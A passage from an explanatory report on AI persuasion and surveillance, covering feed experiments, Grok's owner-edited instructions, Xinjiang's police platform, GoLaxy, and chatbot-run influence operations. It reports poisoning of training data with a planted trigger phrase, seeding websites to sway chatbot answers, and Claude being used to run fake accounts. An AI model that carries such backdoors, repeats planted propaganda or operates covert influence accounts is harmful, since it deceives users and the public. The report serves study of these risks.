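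The result on X is less certain than the Facebook voting results. The test of switching the algorithm on included only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen a chronological feed and may have reacted differently from other users. The effect appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

The experiment also does not show that anyone intended the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined real users' feeds from before Twitter became X and found that the algorithm gave Musk's posts disproportionate exposure. But its findings cast doubt on the idea that the algorithm promoted right-leaning accounts because of their politics. The study links greater exposure to provocative content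 and to attention from Musk, either of which may explain why those accounts were promoted.

### Changing what the feed rewards

Other researchers have changed feeds themselves, which is closer to what a malicious owner would do. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each person's feed that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For one week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

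People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale. Those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder, although the extension added only about 11 posts a day on average. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to three or more years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. People also reported changes in anger and sadness while using the feed, but these had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

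Neither change measurably affected how much people used X, so lost advertising revenue might not deter an owner who wanted to make users more hostile. Users might also not notice such a change. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

Stray and colleagues ran their alternative feeds for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, on 9,386 people. On average, the five feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. The feeds did not detectably change people's knowledge of the news or their support for political violence.

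Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds for six months and found about as large an effect as Piccardi and colleagues found in one week, so the effects may not build up over time. However, the two studies made different changes, and Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. They expect a platform to achieve more, partly because people who post would adapt to what the new feed rewarded.

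Chollet was right that feeds can change behaviour and opinion, but the measured effects are much smaller than the term "mind control" suggests. The experiments do not set an upper limit on these effects, because no one has published a test of a feed tuned over many rounds to change a political opinion. A company that tried this might find much larger effects, or that strong convictions barely change however many posts it tests.

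### What Cambridge Analytica had

The scandal that prompted Chollet's warning involved Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that had far less than Facebook did. The firm worked for Republican candidates in the United States, including Donald Trump in 2016. It obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app built by the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan. Around 300,000 people installed the app, which also collected their friends' data, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The firm claimed it could use such data to work out people's personalities and tailor political messages to them.

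In October 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament on her long investigation into Cambridge Analytica. She found that the firm mostly used well-known techniques and widely available technology, and that some of its staff had worried that its marketing overstated what it could do. She also found that it had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries. As a data protection regulator, Denham examined how the firm had used people's information and did not measure how many votes it had changed.

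In experiments on targeting, a strong general message often did about as well as tailored ones, which gives little reason to think the number was large. Cambridge Analytica also had only a copy of some old data and did not control a feed. It could buy advertisements and see who responded, but it could not change what Facebook users saw from their friends or run its own tests on millions of users.

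### Assistants that remember their users

Chatbots have given a few companies a second way to reach a very large audience. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. People also tell chatbots things that a company running a feed would have to guess, such as why they are worried about their job or which argument they found convincing.

Companies are linking these conversations to the other data they hold. According to thezvi, in *AI #152*, a January 2026 newsletter issue, Google introduced a feature that lets its Gemini chatbot draw on a user's Gmail, photos, search history and YouTube history. Gemini could already remember past chats. The feature was off by default, and users could choose which services to connect. An assistant with this information could give much better help with planning a trip. It could also draw on the same information if the company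 that owns it told it to promote something to the user.

The same newsletter reports that OpenAI planned to put advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT wrote. An advertisement beside an answer works much like one beside a search result. Promotion within the answer is more worrying, given how often shoppers in the earlier experiment chose the books a chatbot promoted. A company that sells advertising also has a reason to keep people talking longer, and it could use purchases to measure quickly which approach worked.

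Owners can also change a chatbot's politics. The clearest examples come from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission.

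Two months later, Musk was openly behind the changes. After Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. *The New York Times* asked different versions of Grok a set of political questions and reported in September 2025 that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them. The updates also went badly wrong in July. Soon after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised.

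These cases show that an owner can change a chatbot's answers for all its users within a day by editing a few lines of instructions. It is unclear from these cases how many users changed their minds, and many of Grok's users may have ignored its opinions or never asked for them.

### What an owner could hide

Outside researchers have a good chance of detecting a strong slant that affects everyone. Gauthier and colleagues needed only 784 volunteers with a browser extension to show that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. But if an owner changed the feeds of 1% of users, perhaps undecided voters in a few districts, a sample that size would include only about eight affected volunteers, and their feeds would be hard to distinguish from those of people with unusual tastes.

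Changes in behaviour are even harder to measure. If about three-quarters of people vote, a study that compares two groups of 2,500 would typically misjudge an effect on turnout by about 1.2 percentage points because of chance, which is five times the effect of Facebook's 2012 reminder. Researchers would need more than 500,000 people to cut the typical error to half the size of that effect, or fewer if they knew who had voted before. They would also need to know that the company had changed something, and to compare people who received the change with similar people who did not. Facebook controlled who saw its reminder, but outsiders rarely have that control. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment only because X let users choose between two feeds, and they note that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

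Companies publish some useful information, but it leaves gaps. X has published code for its feed, but the feed's settings can differ between groups of users. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the incident in May 2025, but a company can change a model's politics through training, which those instructions would not show. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and notice if its answers shift for everyone. They are much less likely to notice a slant that appears only for users whose chat history shows they are undecided, because the researchers' test accounts would have no such history.

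A slant strong enough to influence a whole country would be harder to hide, because it would have to reach many people for a long time, giving researchers and journalists more chances to notice it.

Even when outsiders detect a slant, they usually need emails, test records or a witness to show it was deliberate. A long programme of secret experiments would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas a change to a chatbot's instructions might involve only one person. If xAI's account of the February 2025 incident is correct, a single employee changed what Grok would tell people about the company's owner, and users discovered the change by prompting Grok to output its instructions.

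## What do states already have?

A government can use a behaviour-steering system to predict who will resist its rule and stop them, or to influence what people believe. Most of the evidence of grave harm concerns the first use. Leaked police files and the testimony of former detainees document mass detention in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Investigations of state influence operations have found many attempts but few measured effects.

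### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the platform in detail. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use with the platform, and a security company in Berlin reverse-engineered it. The researchers could read the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but they had no password and never saw the central system.

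The platform receives data from checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, devices that detect nearby phones, and records of parcel deliveries. Officials add more during compulsory home visits. The app's code and screens show what can make someone a suspect.

| Data | Examples of what the authorities treat as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Locations of phones, ID cards and vehicles | Disappearing from the records, or using a phone or car registered to someone else |
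| Electricity use | Using an unusual amount |
| Residence and travel records | Leaving the registered area without permission, or staying abroad "too long" |
| Phone inspections | Using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp |
| Home visits | Avoiding the neighbours and seldom using the front door |
| Family ties | Having a relative with a new phone number or foreign links |

When someone meets one of these conditions, the platform can send a local official an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or their relatives, records details such as bank accounts and family members, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. The platform can also send warnings to checkpoints, so police can stop people as they travel. Supervisors use the app to score how well officials complete these tasks.

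### From a flag to a camp

A leaked Chinese government bulletin shows that the authorities detained about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang over about a week in June 2017. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, published the bulletin in 2019 with other secret papers known as the China Cables. The platform had produced 24,412 names. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the authorities sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training" centres, criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. They could not deal with another 5,508 at the time.

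A second leak gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of planning or supporting violence. They detained one woman, "Ms. T", because the platform had flagged her links to "sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and found that it belonged to her sister.

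The camps also tried to change what people believed. A manual in the China Cables describes a points system that scored detainees on their "ideological transformation", study and discipline. The scores helped determine whether they could contact their families and when they could leave. Former detainees have described torture and deaths in the camps. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2022) reports that the United Nations human rights office concluded that year that the abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

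The Chinese government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication" and said the centres provided job training and had ended terrorist attacks. Experts who examined the papers for ICIJ judged them authentic. Human Rights Watch checked the Aksu list in several ways, including by showing it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives on it.

### How much of this was prediction?

The platform may not have predicted much. Human Rights Watch found that it seemed to rely heavily on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else, but could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese classified documents, told ICIJ that the platform used machine learning and substituted AI for human judgement.

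Officials did not always follow the system carefully either. One told Human Rights Watch that after the authorities set quotas for arrests, his colleagues began detaining people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Later, exhausted officials asked leading questions so they could mark someone as harmless and move on. The platform would have stored the answers as facts.

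Even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people if it searched a whole population for something rare. If 1,000 of 13 million people were planning an attack, a system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 130,000 innocent people. A government that cared about false alarms could not detain people on that basis. But official documents in Xinjiang told police to detain everyone "who ought to be taken", and the China Cables directed them to arrest people unless they could rule out suspicion.

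Inaccuracy may even help a government frighten people. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that people are afraid partly because they cannot know when they are in danger. But if punishment seems entirely random, people gain little by obeying, so a government that wants compliance needs some link between behaviour and punishment.

It is hard to say how many people the authorities would have detained without the platform, because they also had arrest quotas, a network of street-corner police stations and 200,000 officials assigned to visit homes. Mao's government restricted people's movements without computers. Human Rights Watch argues that the newer technology lets the authorities impose similar controls selectively, confining some people while leaving others free to travel for work.

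By 2018 and 2019, officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose Uyghurs for factory work in other parts of China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the company behind the platform had built a similar system for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, a city in another region with many Muslims. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The report does not show whether anyone built the system.

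### Facial recognition and protest in China

The records from Xinjiang do not show whether AI surveillance reduces protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this across China. It compared local police contracts for facial recognition with 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports.

Simply comparing unrest in places where police have more or less AI would be misleading, because police buy more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a large local district, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the following quarter. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since a storm can keep protesters at home whatever equipment the police have. They estimated how much unrest to expect in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements and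 whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China. They then checked whether this estimate predicted actual unrest less well where police had already bought more AI.

The main result is approximately

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A + other factors

W is the unrest expected from the weather, and A is the amount of AI the local police had bought by the previous quarter, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a prefecture with average police AI (A = 0), raising W by 1 raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. If A is 1, the same increase raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less.

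Cameras seemed to make the AI more effective. In Beraja and colleagues' study, a one-standard-deviation increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by half, according to their summary, or by about 60%, according to their main estimates. Cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no detectable effect. The lack of effect from these other purchases makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local governments.

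The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The main estimate for AI alone just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although two versions with different controls passed it. Police could not control the weather, but they chose where to buy AI, and those places may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Unrest was also very uneven, averaging 2.4 events per prefecture each quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places may have strongly influenced the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

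Police purchases also helped the industry grow. Two years after their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. They became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Similar systems in other countries

Other governments can buy some of this technology or develop their own. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had supplied internet monitoring and censorship systems to countries including Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, according to findings from its leaked files that researchers and journalists published in September 2025. A United Nations investigation reported in March 2025 that Iran was using facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to enforce rules on women's headscarves. Approved users could report a car carrying an uncovered woman, and the owner would receive a warning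 by text message. Police could impound the car after repeated reports. This system detects behaviour and uses penalties to change it, but does not predict it.

The gravest reported use by a democracy is in war. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to score Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as possible targets, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each case before approving a strike. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult. If the officers' account is right, an inaccurate prediction could lead to someone's death almost immediately.

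Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media posts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The case concerned the policy rather than the software, and much of the evidence was about people whose names had come from activist websites. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has also paid the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps it track departures and choose whom to deport.

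Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied whether official records could predict who would commit murder. When the campaign group Statewatch revealed the work in April 2025, the ministry said it was only research. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

Surveillance does not always deter people. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people at banned Pride events. According to most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not fine those who attended. Punishing everyone in a large crowd is difficult, and Hungarians had less reason than Uyghurs to fear being sent to a camp.

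### What GoLaxy said it could do

In 2025, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, raised the possibility that a state had combined detailed profiles with automated propaganda. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of them that September. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe a company that collects data, builds precise profiles and uses AI to spread propaganda on a large scale.

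The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. According to a copy of *The New York Times'* report in the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy claimed it could target individual internet users and reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. Its automated accounts were supposed to look like real people and adapt to the people they talked to. Publicly, the company said it gathered data and analysed public sentiment.

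DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The profiles show that GoLaxy was interested in these people, but not that it sent them messages or that any such messages worked. Much of the information about politicians is also public.

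GoLaxy has plausible links to the Chinese state. Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda* reports that an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and that the Vanderbilt researchers believe it ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied to *The New York Times* that it had built a bot network or worked on elections. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says only that the firm "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military.

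Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) warns that such tools could quickly shape opinion on a massive scale without detection, but the published accounts of GoLaxy's documents report no measured change in anyone's opinion. GoLaxy, like Cambridge Analytica, had a reason to exaggerate to its customers. The documents are good evidence that someone in China wanted to sell such a system and expected the government to want one.

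### Operations that AI companies have exposed

AI companies can see some state-linked operations because the operators use their chatbots. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to them, which made the posts look popular. The operators also used it to write reviews of their performance. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write posts in German about Germany's federal election that year. It ran a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers and an X account with more than 27,000 followers. OpenAI found little sign that real people were paying much attention to either operation.

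OpenAI reported a larger effort in February 2026. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Other reports the user uploaded described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and attempts to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad, including by spreading false news of one dissident's death. OpenAI found some matching posts about Takaichi, which had attracted little attention. The intimidation may have done more harm, since it can frighten its target without reaching a wide audience.

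In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the political views the operators had given that account. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seemed to want long-term relationships instead, so view counts may be a poor measure of their success. Anthropic thought the campaigns looked like the work of states but could not confirm it.

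Google has been similarly cautious in its reports. In January 2025, it said Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of the Gemini chatbot use it had linked to influence operations. They mostly used it for research, translation and writing. In February 2026, Google said it had seen no evidence of successful automation or breakthrough capabilities in the campaigns it observed.

Democracies run covert campaigns too. In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. It concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was probably responsible. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, but the researchers found limited engagement from real users.

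None of these reports measured persuasion, and the followers and views they count may include other bots and people who already agree. The companies also see only the operators they catch using their products. A careful intelligence agency could run an openly available model on its own computers, so the reports may overrepresent the weakest operations.

### Seeding the sources that chatbots use

A state can also try to reach people through chatbots they trust. Chatbots learn from web pages during training, and many search the web before answering, so propaganda published online can end up in their answers. A group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was aimed partly at AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming".

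Estimates of its success vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 10 chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues tested different claims, questions and chatbots. In a Harvard journal that August, they reported that four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%. They concluded that the chatbots cited the network mainly when few reliable sources covered a subject, and that the cause was probably this lack of sources rather than successful grooming.

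Neither study measured how many people ask such questions or believe the answers. An obscure claim might be easy to plant because nobody has rebutted it, but few people will ask about it until it becomes news. The best time to plant a claim may be the first hours after an event, before reliable reports appear.

Governments may also pay for this service openly. In a US filing from September 2025, the company Clock Tower X disclosed a $6 million contract to work on Israel's behalf. The work included creating websites and other content to influence how GPT models presented their answers. The filing did not show whether this succeeded.

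Changing a model's behaviour through its training data may take fewer planted documents than researchers once assumed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. Changing how a model describes a war would probably be harder, because many other documents would contradict the planted ones.

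### Has any state joined prediction and influence?

No public evidence shows that a state has a working feedback loop for changing individual people's beliefs. The authorities in Xinjiang have come closest, using coercion. The platform flagged people, officials acted and reported back, and authorities used the platform again when deciding whether to release detainees. Camp staff rewarded or punished people according to how much their beliefs seemed to have changed, but nothing in the leaked papers suggests that AI chose what to teach each person. The influence operation that Anthropic found automated part of the loop by using Claude to react to real users' posts, but Anthropic did not report that the operators measured changes in opinion and used them to improve the system.

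A repressive state would struggle to measure what people really believe. People who fear punishment have good reason to say what the government wants to hear, so a system trained on what they say could learn how to make them pretend. That may be enough for a government that only wants obedience, but one that wants real belief would need evidence people cannot easily fake, such as what they read in private. Collecting that evidence would require surveillance, which would give people another reason to hide their views.

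Internal records could show that a state had used predictions about individuals to influence them and had measured the results. The most convincing records would link the predictions to the messages each person received and to their later behaviour, and compare these people with similar people who received no messages. A contract that paid a company according to measured changes in opinion would also be informative. A sales presentation or a large collection of profiles would not be enough.

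A state could have a successful system that it keeps secret, but secrecy can also make a failed system look successful. A company like GoLaxy can make claims that its customers cannot check, and officials can send their superiors false reports, as some did in Xinjiang. Foreign researchers who later obtain documents containing these claims may mistake them for results.

Influence systems are also easier to keep secret than mass detention. Satellite images helped reveal the camps in Xinjiang, and families noticed when relatives disappeared. Even so, the China Cables did not become public until more than two years after the first bulletins. A system that changed people's news or chatbot answers would leave no buildings to photograph, and the people it influenced might never notice anything to report.

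## Are these systems different in kind from older propaganda and advertising?

Much of what platforms and states do with AI has an older counterpart. Secret police kept files on people's friends and habits, and mail-order companies printed coded coupons to learn which advertisement sold more. These older methods sometimes contributed to terrible harm, but often achieved very little. Comparing AI with them helps to estimate its marginal risk, or the risk it adds to what was already possible.

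### Why people may be hard to manipulate

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. People check what others tell them, which he and other researchers call epistemic vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them, so they tend to distrust a stranger who obviously wants something. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) cites Mercier for the finding that propaganda is much less effective than policymakers long presumed. Danning adds that it often works only on people who already lean towards its message.

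*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), an essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, reports one explanation based on evolution. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have removed the easiest ways to manipulate people. If so, a stranger is unlikely to find words or images that reliably make people act against their interests after a short conversation.

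Past deliberate attempts fit this. MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, though Barnes has the impression that it was not especially well run. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, a period with two presidential campaigns.

Vigilant people can still be persuaded. In experiments, AI systems changed opinions by presenting many facts, and people hardly noticed when more of those facts were false. People may be better at judging a speaker's motives than at checking unfamiliar claims. The evolutionary argument also applies only to brief contact with someone we have no reason to trust. Trusting friends and relatives usually helped our ancestors, so selection against that trust was much weaker, and people may extend it to an assistant that has given them good advice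 for a year.

### Past alarms and rival persuaders

People have often overestimated the dangers of new media. Barnes thinks most past warnings that society was losing its ability to tell truth from falsehood were wrong, so she would want stronger evidence for new ones. Forgers could fake photographs long before AI, for example, without causing much harm. More recently, fears about Cambridge Analytica went beyond what the evidence supported.

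Soon after the release of ChatGPT, sceptics argued that a million more articles against vaccines would change little, because anyone who wants such arguments can already find more than they will ever read. Writing a version for each audience would help, but with quickly diminishing returns. The sceptics were more concerned about a bot that spends months as someone's online friend and occasionally slips in a political message, though they doubted that such bots would become common. They reasoned that most people ignore strangers who message them, websites can demand payment or proof of identity, customers would abandon a company that they caught faking a friendship, and scams would be more profitable than politics.

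These defences work best against outsiders. A website's identity checks do not protect users from its operator, and nobody screens out an assistant they chose themselves. Fear of a backlash should deter a soft-drink company more than an intelligence agency, which can deny running the bots.

Competition is another reason for doubt, because if every campaign has the same tools, much of their effect may cancel out, as it does with advertising. But some campaigns have far more money and better access than others. Governments and large companies may get the best bots first, and platforms may tolerate bots that repeat mainstream opinions while banning the rest. AI would then mostly help established views crowd out dissent. In a country that has banned the opposition, there is no rival campaign to offset the government's.

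### German radio before and after Hitler took office

A medium's political effect can depend heavily on who controls it, as it did with radio in Germany in the early 1930s. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares how support for the Nazis changed in places with and without access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government used radio in the campaign for the last competitive election, held that March, and Nazi support grew faster in those places.

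Radio helped Hitler once he was in office, but it did not bring him there. Broadcasters had no data on individual listeners and sent everyone the same programme, yet a change in who controlled radio was enough to turn it against democracy.

The effect of the anti-Semitic broadcasts that followed also depended on the audience. According to Danning's summary of the same study, they led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and fewer where it had been weak. This is what Mercier's view would predict, and it shows that propaganda can do serious harm without converting anyone who was hostile to it.

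### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station, had first attracted listeners with music, gossip and phone-in shows. During the genocide it called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

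*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how many people took part in the Rwandan genocide because of radio broadcasts calling for it. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others, more or less at random. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how much of each village had reception and compared this with the number of people later prosecuted there for violence. An increase of one standard deviation in reception was associated with a 12% to 13% increase in participation. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the terrain probably does not explain the result.

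Across the country, he attributed about 51,000 of roughly 509,000 prosecuted perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. He did not estimate how many deaths the station caused. The share was larger among members of organised militias and their accomplices, at about 22,000 of 77,000. He attributed only 6,000 of those 22,000 to reception in their own village and the other 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages, perhaps because the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face.

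Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, argues that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's figures only about 20% of the population had reception. Rwandans listened in bars and markets, and they may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

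If exposure was poorly measured, the true effect could be larger or smaller than the estimate. Random errors in measuring exposure usually make an effect look weaker than it is. Errors linked to the terrain could bias the estimate in either direction, because terrain also affects where people live and work.

Danning also objects to the result itself. He cites a reanalysis by Nyseth Brehm, which found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing in communes, which are much larger than villages. In his own test, adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions for villages that weren't used to fit it. Neither finding rules out a modest effect. Grouping villages into communes hides differences between neighbouring villages, and a factor behind a tenth of the violence might improve the predictions too little to detect.

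Interviews with perpetrators suggest that personal contact mattered more than radio in the Rwandan genocide. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus argues that the radio station RTLM was not a primary cause. Danning reports that Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators, that local people had drawn most of them in, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?* quotes Straus's conclusion that the station had at worst a "second-order impact". Straus accepts in the 2019 version of his article that its broadcasts instigated some attacks, particularly around the capital.

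The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because if radio accounted for 10% of participation, the other 90% had other causes. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* adds that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove Straus's main argument, that radio mattered only in a broader context of violence. Every village in the data was in a country where the violence was already under way or about to begin.

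Rwanda is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument about AI. RTLM could not tailor its messages or measure its listeners' responses, yet it may have drawn tens of thousands of people into genocide. A government does not need AI to incite mass killing. But the station also worked alongside militias, official orders and a civil war, and people who killed could take their victims' property. It could truthfully tell listeners that the government would protect killers, and a chatbot with no armed force behind it could not offer that protection. However, a regime that already has militias and a population hostile to the intended victims might need only a modest improvement in its propaganda to cause enormous additional harm.

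### What AI might change

Barnes argues that the main limit on older persuasion was the time persuaders could spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can hire a friend for every voter. At a wage of $20 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs $3.33. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents in computing for each chatbot conversation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the 2025 study behind the cost estimates Simon cites. This is a very large reduction, though only in the cost of talking.

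Door-to-door canvassers already used two-way conversation to persuade people, and its advantage over a one-way message varies. In the British experiments, talking to a model was much more persuasive than reading its messages, but Chen and colleagues found no such advantage over a good video. In their first experiment, participants either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he wanted cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and both effects had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model, and a newer one might have been more persuasive than the video.

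In the experiments on targeted messages, knowledge of the individual has so far added little to persuasion. Good salespeople also knew their customers as individuals. Such knowledge matters more for coercion, because a government that wants to arrest its critics has to find out who they are.

Measuring people's responses has become much faster. A mail-order company waited weeks for customers to return its coupons, while a platform can compare two versions of a message within minutes and let software choose the winner. AI developers can also pay people to report their opinions after talking to an AI. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. She cautioned that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe or will act on next month. The results so far support her caution, since training on measured changes in opinion helped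 a small model considerably but commercial ones very little.

A long relationship with an AI has no close precedent in propaganda. Barnes describes two forms it could take. One is a companion that influences its users as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that users trust it on questions they cannot check and let it filter their news. Neither would have to change users' minds permanently, because users would keep coming back before the effect wore off. In 2021 Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible well before AI systems could plan over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up".

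Chatbots now converse as fluently as Barnes expected, and hundreds of millions of people use them, but we do not know whether they can shape opinions as a partner does. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect in Kalla's experiment, but his participants may not have come to depend on the chatbot as Barnes imagines. Past propaganda is a poor guide because no government could ever give each citizen a trusted private adviser. Influence through such an adviser is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind, though it also has the least evidence behind it.

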